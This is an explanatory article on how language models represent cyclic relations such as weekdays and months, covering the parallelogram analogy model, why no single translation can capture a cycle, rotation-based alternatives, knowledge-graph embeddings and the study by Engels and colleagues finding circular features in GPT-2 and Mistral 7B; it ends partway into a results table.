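# Weekdays and months on circles: a test of the idea that relations are translations

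## What does it mean for a relation between words to be a translation?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It handles every word as a long list of numbers, which is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. Since the 1970s, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed that relations between words are steps in such a space. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" would have the same length and direction as the step from "king" to "queen". In geometry, a step that is the same from every starting point is called a translation.

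Weekdays and months are a hard case for this idea because they repeat. Seven days after Monday it is Monday again, and twelve months after March it is March again. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reported that two small, openly available models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, arrange the weekdays and the months in order on circles. On a circle, "three days after" looks more like a rotation than a translation.

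### From tokens to activations and back

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives typical sizes for a small model as about 50,000 vocabulary entries and about 768 numbers for each token in the text. The model looks up each token's row of numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. At this point "March" has the same numbers whether the sentence is about spring or soldiers.

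Context enters through the layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the step from one layer to the next as

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}.$$

Here $h^{l}$ is a token's activation at layer $l$, meaning the vector for that token after the layer. Researchers also call it the hidden state or the residual stream. The term $a^{l}$ comes from the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $f^{l}$ comes from the feed-forward part, which works on that token's vector alone. Every layer adds something to the activation, so the activation of "Tuesday" in "three days after Tuesday" can hold much more information than the word's entry in the table.

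After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A second table, the unembedding matrix, holds one vector per vocabulary entry, and a token's logit is the dot product of this activation with that token's vector, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities. If the logit of "Friday" is higher by 1 than the logit of "Thursday", the model rates "Friday" about 2.7 times as likely to come next.

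Translations are appealing partly because of how the readout works. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to the last activation changes each token's logit by the dot product of $v$ with that token's unembedding vector, whatever the activation was before. Models usually normalise the activation just before the readout, so in practice this holds only approximately. Adding a vector earlier in the network is not guaranteed to have such a predictable effect, because the layers that follow are not linear.

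### The parallelogram model

The idea that relations are translations is older than language models. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) treated concepts as points in a multidimensional space and an analogy "A is to B as C is to what?" as a geometry problem. The ideal answer lies at the same distance and in the same direction from C as B does from A, so its coordinates are $b - a + c$. The points $a$, $b$, $c$ and the ideal answer are the corners of a parallelogram, so this is called the parallelogram model.

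In a two-dimensional example, "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (3, 1) and "king" at (1, 4). The difference vector from "man" to "woman" is (2, 0). Adding it to "king" gives (3, 4), and if the relation is a translation, "queen" lies at or near that point.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson tested the model on people. They took a three-dimensional map of 30 mammals, which the psychologist Nancy Henley had derived from ratings of how dissimilar the animals are, and built 30 problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", each with four possible answers. Thirty-five students ranked the answers. About 71% of first choices went to the animal nearest the ideal point and under 5% to the farthest. Random guessing would have given each answer 25%.

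Forty years later the model returned in work on word vectors. A training program learns one vector per word from large amounts of text, and unlike an activation, the vector stays the same in every sentence. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found in 2013 that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) turned this into a test with 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family members) and 10,675 about grammar (plurals, tenses, comparatives). The procedure computes $b - a + c$, then searches the vocabulary, skipping the three words in the question, for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.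 An answer must be exactly the expected word, so a synonym counts as a mistake. The paper's best method for questions about meaning, with 640 numbers per word, answered 55% of those questions and 59% of the grammar questions correctly.

The test fails unless the search skips the question words. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) ran the search on word vectors of the same type without excluding any words. The nearest word to $b - a + c$ was $c$ itself in 93% of cases and $b$ in another 5%. The difference $b - a$ is often so short that adding it to $c$ gives a point still close to $c$. Once the search excludes $c$, the answer may simply be the nearest neighbour of $c$, and for plurals Linzen got 70% right by ignoring $a$ and $b$ and returning that neighbour. Across all categories the difference vector still helped, with the full method scoring 60%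 in one of his spaces, against about 24% for the nearest neighbour of $c$. So there is evidence for shared difference vectors, though much less than the headline accuracies suggest.

Linzen also reversed the questions. Accuracy was 69% on city-to-state questions and 17% on state-to-city questions, which he explains by the fact that many cities share one state. A translation keeps different points apart, so it cannot move Chicago and Springfield to the same place, and a many-to-one relation can fit the model only roughly. Weekdays do not have this problem, since moving three days ahead takes different weekdays to different weekdays, but they still do not fit the model because they form a cycle.

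The parallelogram model is still in use. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave 846 analogy problems to six language models and compared their answers with people's. Human raters scored the answers of five of the six models slightly higher than the people's answers, by at most 0.18 on a seven-point scale, and the better answers fitted the parallelogram more closely. But they measured the fit with GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, so the result supports the parallelogram as a description of what makes an analogy good and is much weaker evidence that the language models compute with parallelograms in their own activations.

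### One direction per concept

In research on language models, the translation idea became part of a broader claim, the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues summarise the hypothesis as it stood in 2023 in two parts. First, every concept that a model represents lies along a single direction, a one-dimensional line in the space of activations. Second, each activation is a sparse sum of such directions, meaning that only a few of the many available directions contribute to it.

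Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the claim about directions precise. They noticed that researchers used "linear" to mean different things: that pairs such as "king" and "queen" all differ along one line, that a linear formula can read the concept off an activation, or that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept and nothing else. Under their definition, which is based on the pairs, the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" must be a positive multiple of one fixed vector, and so must the difference between "woman" and "man". This is a weaker condition than requiring a parallelogram, because the differences must point the same way but may vary in length. They applied this definition to output words and a counterpart to input contexts, and proved that the direction for output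 words can also be used to read the concept and the direction for contexts to change it. They then found such directions for a variety of concepts in LLaMA-2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters.

The formal treatment covers only concepts with two values, such as male and female or English and French. A line is enough to represent two values, but weekdays have seven, and the definition doesn't specify what shape seven values should form.

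*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states the claim about sums most clearly. Each feature $i$ (a property of the input that the network represents) has a direction $W_i$ and a strength $x_i$, and the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, with most strengths at zero. This sparsity matters because a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs more features than that. Elhage and colleagues showed how very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present together. When each feature was rarely present, it stored extra ones along directions that were no longer perpendicular, despite the interference this caused. They call this superposition.

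Researchers disagree about what "linear" should cover. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Engels and colleagues question only the claim about single dimensions. A circle lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear subspace.

### Translations, rotations and affine maps

A translation moves every point by the same arrow. Sliding a sheet of paper across a table without turning it does this to the dots on the sheet. In the example with "king" and "queen", the arrow is (2, 0), which moves (1, 1) to (3, 1) and (1, 4) to (3, 4).

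Turning the sheet about a pin is a rotation, and its arrows differ from dot to dot. A quarter turn about the origin sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (2, 0) to (0, 2), so a dot twice as far from the pin moves twice as far. The point under the pin does not move. Four quarter turns return every dot to its starting place, whereas repeated slides in one direction carry it farther away. In a space of 768 dimensions, a rotation here means turning points within one chosen plane and leaving the perpendicular directions unchanged.

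An affine map multiplies a point by a fixed matrix and then adds a fixed vector: $x \mapsto Mx + t$. It can stretch and slant a flat sheet as well as slide and turn it, but it keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. For example, the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(2x + 1, y)$ doubles the width of the sheet and shifts it one unit to the right. A translation is an affine map whose matrix leaves every point where it is, and a rotation about any centre is an affine map whose matrix does the turning. In 768 dimensions, a translation has 768 adjustable numbers, and a general affine map has 589,824 more in its matrix. With only seven weekdays to fit, a good fit by an affine map is far weaker evidence than a good fit by a translation.

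### Tools for looking at activations

Nobody can see 768 dimensions, so researchers project the points onto a plane. Principal component analysis subtracts the points' average and finds the direction along which they spread out most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those already found. Plotting the points along the first two of these directions, or components, gives the flat picture that keeps the most spread, but those two are not always the most interesting. In the weekday activations that Engels and colleagues isolated, the circle usually appears in components two and three, because the first tracks how strongly the weekday feature is present. The method also measures only spread, so a shape can be large and play no part in what the model does next.

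Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the directions in the sparse sum. An SAE is a small network trained on a model's activations. It has a dictionary of vectors, more of them than the activation has dimensions, and it rebuilds each activation $x$ as a weighted sum of these vectors with no negative weights. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the number of vectors in use, so the SAE learns to use few. Researchers then inspect which texts activate each vector. One vector might respond to French text and another to the names of months. SAEs are designed on the assumption that activations are sums of directions. If a concept fills a circle, the SAE has to cover it with several vectors that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping such vectors.

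Neither tool tests whether a model uses the structure on the plot. To test that, researchers intervene by changing an activation while the model runs and observing the output. A common method is activation patching. Researchers run the model on "two days from Monday", store an activation, and then replace the corresponding activation with it during a run on "two days from Friday". If the answer moves from Sunday to Wednesday, that activation carried the starting day and later layers relied on it. Researchers usually measure how much the difference between the two answers' logits changes. Engels and colleagues cite earlier research that found GPT-2 arranges the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U-shape, which turned out to have no causal role. Steering is an intervention that aims to change behaviour, and its simplest version adds one fixed vector to the activation, which is again a translation.

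### Three days after Tuesday

We can number the weekdays from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Three days after Tuesday is then 1 + 3 = 4, which is Friday. Three days after Saturday is 5 + 3 = 8, but no day has the number 8, so we subtract 7 and get 1, which is Tuesday. This is addition modulo 7, which means adding and then keeping the remainder after division by 7. For months the modulus is 12. With January as 0, four months after November is 10 + 4 = 14, which leaves 2, or March. Engels and colleagues tested language models on this arithmetic, using all 49 combinations of a weekday and a shift of one to seven days and all 144 combinations of a month and a shift of one to twelve months.

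The relation "three days after" adds 3 to the day's number for Monday through Thursday and subtracts 4 for Friday through Sunday, because the count wraps around.

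## Why can no single translation carry every day to the day three days later?

If the seven days are numbered in order and each moves three days ahead, four of the numbers change by +3 and three by −4, so the changes add up to zero. The changes also cancel under any other numbering, and wherever a model places the days in a space of any number of dimensions.

Let $x_0$ be the activation for Monday, $x_1$ for Tuesday and so on up to $x_6$ for Sunday, with subscripts that start again at 0 after 6. The difference vector for "three days after" is $x_{i+3} - x_i$ for day $i$. Over the whole week each day is the starting point once and the destination once, so each activation enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

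$$\sum_{i=0}^{6} (x_{i+3} - x_i) = 0.$$

If one fixed vector $v$ carried every day to the day three days later, seven steps would add up to $7v$. Seven steps also lead from Monday back to Monday, so $7v$ would have to be zero, and so would $v$. Monday would then be at the same point as Thursday, Thursday at the same point as Sunday, and so on through Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday and Friday, leaving all seven days at one point.

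The weaker condition of Park and colleagues, that the differences point the same way but may vary in length, also fails. The seven differences add up to zero, and positive multiples of one vector can do that only if the vector is zero.

This argument doesn't depend on the days lying on a circle. Seven points on a straight line or scattered at random give the same total. A single translation fails because repeating the relation leads back to the starting point. "Six months after" returns after two steps, so a single vector $v$ for it would need $2v = 0$. "Four months after" returns after three steps, so its vector would also have to be zero. That would put January, May and September at one point but allow February to be somewhere else.

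The obvious way to estimate a relation's vector is to average the difference vectors over many examples, which also minimizes the total squared error. Over a complete cycle the differences average to zero, so the best single translation for "three days after" leaves every day where it is. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each day is then 1.95 from its target, nearly the circle's full diameter.

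Leaving out the wrap-around changes the average, and on a circle it does so in a misleading way. Take the eleven steps from January to February, February to March and so on up to December. Each month in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses to the vector from January to December, and the average is

$$\frac{x_{\text{Dec}} - x_{\text{Jan}}}{11}.$$

If the months lay at equal distances on a straight line, the average of the eleven steps from January to December would be exactly one step forward. On a circle, December is next to January, so the average points backwards from January and is only one eleventh as long as a real step. By symmetry, it points forwards from June to July, on the far side of the circle, but it is too short by the same factor.

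### Does the translation have to land exactly?

A model answers correctly whenever the right day gets the highest score at the readout, and each day scores highest across a whole region of the space. So a vector might produce the right answers even if adding it doesn't move each day's activation exactly onto that of the target day.

With a linear readout it can't do this for the whole week. Let the score of day $j$ at activation $x$ be $w_j \cdot x + b_j$, where $w_j$ is the day's unembedding vector and $b_j$ is a constant. Suppose that the scores pick the correct day for every unchanged activation. In particular, day $i$ beats the next day at $x_i$:

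$$w_i \cdot x_i + b_i > w_{i+1} \cdot x_i + b_{i+1}.$$

Now suppose that adding $v$ makes the scores pick the next day, whatever the starting day:

$$w_{i+1} \cdot (x_i + v) + b_{i+1} > w_i \cdot (x_i + v) + b_i.$$

Adding the two inequalities removes every term without $v$ and leaves

$$w_{i+1} \cdot v > w_i \cdot v.$$

In words, $v$ gives each day a fixed bonus, and the bonuses must increase from Monday through Sunday. But Monday comes after Sunday, so Monday's bonus must also be larger than Sunday's, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for "three days after", where the bonuses must increase from Monday to Thursday to Sunday and eventually back to Monday.

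The proof shows that no single vector works for all seven days, but it doesn't rule out one that works for six. If the bonuses rise from Monday to Sunday and the original scores fall off steeply enough away from the correct day, one vector can move Monday through Saturday forward correctly and fail only on Sunday, where the week wraps around. A steering test that omits Sunday could miss the failure.

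A single translation still fails if the activation is normalised just before the readout, as long as the normalisation only divides the activation by its length and the readout adds no constants. The division multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, so their order doesn't change. If the readout adds constants, the proof no longer holds, because the constants' weight relative to the rest of the score varies with the input day.

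The proof no longer applies if the search excludes the input words, as the standard analogy test does. The search then doesn't have to rank the next day above the starting day, so the second inequality drops out. Even adding a zero vector, which changes nothing, can get every answer right. If Tuesday ranks second at Monday's activation, Wednesday ranks second at Tuesday's, and so on, then excluding the starting day always gives the right answer.

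The proof also doesn't apply if there is a nonlinear layer between the added vector and the readout, because the effect of $v$ on the scores can then depend on the day. A later section covers what added vectors do inside real models.

### Monday is to Tuesday as Thursday is to what?

We can test the parallelogram model by hand on an ideal circle. If the days are at the corners of a regular heptagon of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and each following day 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees further anticlockwise, then Tuesday is at (0.6235, 0.7818). The difference vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.3765, 0.7818).

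Thursday is at (−0.9010, 0.4339). Adding the difference vector gives

$$(-0.9010,\ 0.4339) + (-0.3765,\ 0.7818) = (-1.2775,\ 1.2157).$$

This point has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with Thursday, 0.83 with Wednesday and 0.35 with Friday. The search excludes Thursday because it is in the question, so it returns Wednesday, the day before.

The other days work the same way. Monday to Sunday lie at about 0, 51, 103, 154, 206, 257 and 309 degrees, and the search returns the allowed day whose angle is closest to the translated point's angle.

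| Question: Monday is to Tuesday as … | Angle after the translation | Answer returned | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 81° | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | 109° | Thursday | Thursday |
| Thursday | 136° | Wednesday | Friday |
| Friday | 165° | Thursday | Saturday |
| Saturday | 198° | Friday | Sunday |
| Sunday | 0° | Wednesday and Saturday tie | Monday, which the search excludes |

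The difference vector points at about 116 degrees, between Wednesday and Thursday, so adding it pulls every day towards that part of the circle. This moves Tuesday and Wednesday forwards in the week but Thursday, Friday and Saturday backwards. Sunday lands exactly in Monday's direction, and the search can't return Monday because it is in the question.

Only two of the six answers are right, and one of those depends on the exclusion, without which the answer for Wednesday would be Wednesday. The results for "three days after" are worse. On the same heptagon, "Monday is to Thursday as X is to what?" gives the wrong day or a tie for all six remaining values of X. The vector from Monday to Thursday is almost as long as the diameter, so adding it moves every day to the Thursday and Friday side of the circle.

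Real activations also vary in directions outside the plane of the circle. This variation can change individual answers, but it can't make the seven differences equal, for the reason given at the start.

### Rotating about the centre

A rotation gives each day its own difference vector. If $c$ is the centre of the circle, the map

$$x \mapsto c + R_k(x - c), \qquad R_k = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta_k & -\sin\theta_k \\ \sin\theta_k & \cos\theta_k \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_k = \frac{360k}{7}\text{ degrees},$$

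moves every weekday forward by $k$ days. For $k = 3$ the angle is about 154.3 degrees and the matrix is

$$R_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.9010 & -0.4339 \\ 0.4339 & -0.9010 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the centre of the circle at the origin, rotating Tuesday at (0.6235, 0.7818) anticlockwise by three-sevenths of a turn gives (−0.9010, −0.4339), which is Friday. The same rotation takes Saturday at (−0.2225, −0.9749) to Tuesday, so the wrap-around needs no special treatment.

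Multiplying the formula out gives $R_k x + (c - R_k c)$, so a single rule covers all seven days, but it needs a matrix. For $k = 3$, its difference vectors all have length 1.95 and point in seven evenly spaced directions, so they add up to zero.

Rotations about the same centre also combine as shifts do. Turning by $\theta_a$ and then by $\theta_b$ is the same as turning by $\theta_a + \theta_b$, so $R_a R_b = R_{a+b}$. Three days and then five days make eight days, and eight sevenths of a turn ends in the same place as one seventh, so $R_3R_5 = R_1$. Applying $R_3$ seven times makes three full turns and leaves everything where it started. Moving three days back ends on the same weekday as moving four days forward.

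The idea of learning such rotations from examples goes back at least to *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000). Their system stores each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. One of their tasks was arithmetic modulo 10, with the ten digits as concepts and the nine operations from −4 to +4 as relations, which makes 90 facts such as "9, +3, 2". They trained the system on 70 randomly chosen facts, using vectors with only two numbers each, and it completed the other 20 correctly. The ten learned vectors formed a nearly regular decagon, and the matrices were nearly pure rotations with some stretching.

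The learned decagon was not in counting order. The matrix for +1 turned points by about −108 degrees, or three corners, so the numbers around the decagon ran 0, 3, 6, 9, 2 and so on. This order works as well as the natural one, because every +1 still turns by the same angle. Researchers looking for a circle in a model's activations could therefore find the days on a regular heptagon with one or two corners skipped between each day and the next, and rotation would still work.

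### How much does a fitted affine map prove?

If the weekdays are seven distinct points in a plane, an affine map can send each day to the next, and Sunday back to Monday, only when the points form a regular heptagon that has been stretched, slanted or moved. The days may skip corners as they go around the heptagon. The points then lie on an ellipse. Lángi (2017), in *A Characterization of Affinely Regular Polygons*, calls a polygon affinely regular when an affine map carries each corner to the next.

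A map that shuffles the seven points among themselves leaves their average in place, so we can measure positions from that average and drop the added vector. The map is then a matrix $M$ that returns every point to itself after seven applications. If the points do not all lie on one line, they span the plane, so $M^7$ must be the identity matrix. Apart from the identity, the only real two-by-two matrices with this property are rotations by a multiple of 360/7 degrees, written in coordinates that may be stretched or slanted. If the points do lie on one line, the map can only multiply distances from the average by a real number $a$ with $a^7 = 1$. This means $a = 1$, so no point moves.

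We can learn a lot about the arrangement of the days from an exact affine fit in a plane. An affine map in a plane has six adjustable numbers, four in the matrix and two in the added vector, and each pair of days gives two equations. Three pairs determine the map, as long as the three starting days are not on one line, and the other four pairs test it.

This test becomes uninformative when the activations have enough dimensions. Seven points are in general position when none of them lies in the flat space spanned by the others, which takes at least six dimensions. The six difference vectors from Monday to the other days are then linearly independent, and a matrix can send independent vectors anywhere. An affine map can therefore move every day one day ahead, or rearrange the days in any other order. In a model with 768 numbers per activation, an affine map should fit all seven days with zero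 error, whether or not the activations reflect the cycle.

*Affinely Regular Polygons in an Affine Plane* (Korchmáros and Szőnyi, 2008) surveys a theorem by Bachmann and Schmidt which implies that every seven-cornered figure in a plane is the sum of a single point and three affinely regular heptagons. One heptagon visits its corners in order, one skips one corner at a time, and one skips two. In six dimensions, each kind of heptagon can lie in its own plane, and a single affine map can turn the three planes by one seventh, two sevenths and three sevenths of a turn. Seven points in general position therefore always have an affine map that cycles them, even if they don't form a circle that people would recognise as a calendar.

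If researchers fit the map on five or six days and it then sends a held-out day to the right place, the arrangement must have some regularity that the fitting did not put there. If they project the days onto a plane, they also need to choose that plane without the held-out day, or that day will influence the test. Paccanaro and Hinton's experiment meets this standard, since the 20 facts their model got right played no part in training and the two-dimensional vectors left little freedom in the fit.

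### A straight line and a correction at the end

A model could also find the day three days later without rotation. Suppose it places the days along one direction $u$, with Monday at 0, Tuesday at $u$, and so on up to Sunday at $6u$. Adding $3u$ works for Monday to Thursday, but it moves Friday, Saturday and Sunday to $7u$, $8u$ and $9u$, where there are no days, so a second step has to subtract $7u$ from those three.

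The second step depends on where the point is, so it is not a translation, and it is not an affine map of the line either. It is easy for a neural network, though. Many networks use units that output the larger of zero and their input. For a whole number $s$ from 0 to 13, the expression

$$s - 7\big(\max(0, s-6) - \max(0, s-7)\big)$$

leaves $s$ alone up to 6 and subtracts 7 from there on. Two such units are enough for the correction. This route uses a translation for the part that translations can do, and puts the difficulty of the cycle into a separate operation.

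Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, report this order of operations in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. For "six months after August", the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. For shifts of up to one full cycle, most of its mistakes are on questions where the answer wraps around, as one would expect if the correction is the step more likely to fail. The model represents the sum with Fourier features, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 and are themselves small circles, rather than as a point on a straight line. A later section covers whether any language model turns the weekday circle itself.

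### The same problem in databases of facts

Researchers who build knowledge graphs encountered the limits of translation some years before anyone looked for weekday circles in language models. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a head, a relation and a tail, such as "Paris, capital of, France". A common way to predict facts missing from the database is to learn a vector for every entity and use the geometry of those vectors.

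*Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) proposed TransE, which makes every relation a translation by design. Training moves the sum of the head and relation vectors towards the tail vector for true facts, and away from it for facts corrupted by swapping in a random entity. The paper chose translations mainly because hierarchies are common in these databases, and a translation can represent a hierarchy in the way that a step down the page leads from parent to child on a family tree. On a set of facts about 14,951 entities, TransE ranked the correct entity among its first ten candidates 47.1% of the time, against 44.1% for the best competing method, which had about a hundred times as many parameters.

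Marriage is the simplest relation that TransE cannot handle. If $h + r = t$ and $t + r = h$, then $2r = 0$, the same cancellation as with the weekdays but for a cycle of length two. *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function On Then Performance* (2019) concludes that all entities in a symmetric relation get the same vector. The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) notes that TransE tends to give relations that form cycles a zero vector, because the components cancel.

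*TorusE* (Ebisu and Ichise, 2017) kept the equation $h + r = t$ but changed the space. Its coordinates are numbers modulo 1, so 1.2 and 0.2 are the same position. A weekday can sit at $i/7$, counting from Monday as 0, and "three days after" adds 3/7. Saturday at 5/7 then goes to 8/7, which is the same as 1/7, Tuesday's position. The translation works because each coordinate is a position on a circle, and adding 3/7 is three sevenths of a turn. Ebisu and Ichise changed the space for a different reason, which was that TransE forces all entity vectors to have length 1 during training, and this conflicts with adding vectors. A language model's activations are in an ordinary space, where adding the same nonzero vector repeatedly never leads back to the starting point.

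*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) replaced the translation with rotations. An entity is a list of points, each in its own plane, and a relation is a list of angles, one for each plane. Applying a relation turns each point by its angle, and applying two relations in a row adds their angles. A symmetric relation needs only angles of 0 or 180 degrees. After training on a database of word relations, the angles for "similar to" were all close to 0 or 180 degrees, although the training did not require this.

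Sun and colleagues compared the methods by mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect score is 1. On WN18RR, a set of word relations that includes many symmetric ones, RotatE scored 0.476 and TransE 0.226. On FB15k-237, where the main pattern is that one relation follows from two others in sequence, the scores were 0.338 and 0.294. But Sun and colleagues had also improved the training procedure. With the same training, TransE rose to 0.332 on FB15k-237, while a small version of it stayed at 0.223 on WN18RR. So most of the difference on FB15k-237 came from training, while the geometry seems to matter a great deal on WN18RR. Symmetric relations such as marriage are cycles of length two, so the WN18RR result is good evidence about them but only indirect evidence about weekdays, which form a cycle of length seven.

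TransE and RotatE also fix the geometry before training, so they can show which arrangement works but not which one a network would learn on its own. Nobody built a circle into GPT-2 or Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles by searching the models' activations after training.

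## Do language models hold weekdays and months on circles that affect their answers?

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle with a method meant to find any feature with two or more dimensions, whatever it was about. They posted their study in May 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. After finding circles for weekdays and months, they tested whether models use them to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do use them, at least to keep track of the starting day. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it can't do the arithmetic.

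### Searching for features with more than one dimension

The method relies on how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a circle. Two vectors are enough to span the circle's plane, but the SAE would then need both for nearly every point, and training penalises it for each vector it uses. Many vectors spread around the circle work better because each point then needs only a few nearby ones. Neighbouring vectors have a high cosine similarity, so a circular feature should appear in the dictionary as a group of similar vectors.

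For GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used an SAE with about 25,000 vectors that Joseph Bloom had trained on layer 7. They sorted the vectors into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups by similarity. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs on layers 8, 16 and 24 of the model's 32, using more than a billion tokens.

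Each Mistral SAE has 65,536 vectors, too many for spectral clustering to handle easily, so the clustering method instead linked each vector to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, removed every link with a similarity below 0.5, and counted each connected group as a cluster. At layer 8 this gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 vectors. If the cutoff is too low, nearly all the vectors merge into one cluster, and if it is too high, every vector ends up in its own cluster. The weekday cluster remains over a fairly wide range of cutoffs in between.

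To isolate what each cluster contributes, Engels and colleagues ran the SAE on a large set of activations and rebuilt each activation using only the vectors in that cluster. They dropped activations in which none of these vectors was active. This left a cloud of points for each cluster, without other information from the activations, such as grammar or topic. They then projected each cloud onto its first few principal components and inspected the plots.

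Three clusters stood out in GPT-2 small, one each for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In each cluster, the points lie in order around a circle. The weekday and month circles appear in principal components two and three, while Engels and colleagues plot the years on components three and four. The circle widens as the feature gets stronger, so the full cloud of points looks more like a cone than a flat ring.

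Mistral 7B represents weekdays and months on circles at layer 8, and some other words lie on these circles too. "Weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday. Season words fall among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

The calendar order is unlikely to be luck. Seven points placed around a circle at random have a 1 in 360 chance of falling in calendar order, clockwise or counterclockwise. For twelve points, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. Engels and colleagues looked at only a few flat views of each cluster, so picking the best view can't explain the order of the months.

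The circle of years is odd, because 1999 doesn't lead back to 1900. So a ring of points doesn't by itself show that a model treats a concept as repeating.

The team picked out clusters by hand, looking through roughly 500 of the 1,000 from GPT-2 and about 2,000 of the 2,700 from Mistral. Apart from the weekdays and months, they found no Mistral cluster that was obviously interesting and clearly needed more than one dimension. They suggest that they may have failed to interpret some clusters, that most such features may have more than two dimensions, that the clustering may be too weak, or that there may not be many. The search therefore shows that these circles exist in two small models, but it gives little evidence of how common such features are.

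### When does a feature really need two dimensions?

Two unrelated one-dimensional features can also fill a plane. If a model stored a city's latitude along one direction and its longitude along another, the cities would form a two-dimensional cloud, but we could treat the two features separately without losing anything. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it in this way.

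A feature $f$ assigns a point in a space of some dimension to every input on which it is active. We can rotate and shift the space, then divide its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$. The feature is separable if some choice of rotation, shift and division makes $a$ and $b$ statistically independent, as in the idealised case of latitude and longitude. It is a mixture if, for some such choice, the points fall into two sets that don't overlap, one of which has $b = 0$ throughout. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction and only one breed could be present at a time. A feature is irreducible if it is neither separable nor a mixture.

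Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a cloud comes to each. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other, and the minimum runs over all rotations. It is zero for independent coordinates. On a circle it stays well above zero from every angle, because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible heights. In two dimensions they tried 1,000 angles and estimated the mutual information from counts on a 40-by-40 grid.

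The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into one thin strip:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big), \qquad \epsilon = 0.1.$$

Here $v$ and $c$ set the direction and position of the strip. It extends to either side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. A high value suggests that many of the points belong to a one-dimensional feature unrelated to the rest of the plane.

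For the weekday cluster in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues report a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475, which means that nearly half the points fit into one thin strip. On artificial test data, they took a mixture index of 18% as a sign that a feature was probably not a mixture and 64% as a sign that it probably was, and the weekdays fall between the two. If the days were equally common and sat in tight groups at the corners of a regular heptagon, a strip this thin could hold at most two of them, or 29% of the points. Even that heptagon would count as a mixture under the strict definition, because a line through two corners contains two sevenths of the probability, so a circle of seven days can be irreducible only as a matter of degree.

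The team averaged both indices over several planes for each cluster and ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by $(1 - M) \times S$. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. With another reasonable way of combining the indices, weekdays came 8th and years 12th, but months dropped to 105th. Researchers had already picked out these three clusters by eye, so the ranking is more a check on that choice than an independent discovery of the circles. The team is unsure whether it is failing to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters.

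Both indices measure the shape of a cloud of points, not how the model uses it. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on interventions, under which a feature would be reducible if its parts could function separately. They decided against it because it needs a specific set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search. So they ran separate experiments to test whether models use the circles.

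### Calendar arithmetic

The 49 weekday prompts have the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and the 144 month prompts begin "Let's do some calendar math". The model's answer is whichever day or month name gets the highest logit.

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (expected) | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
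| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

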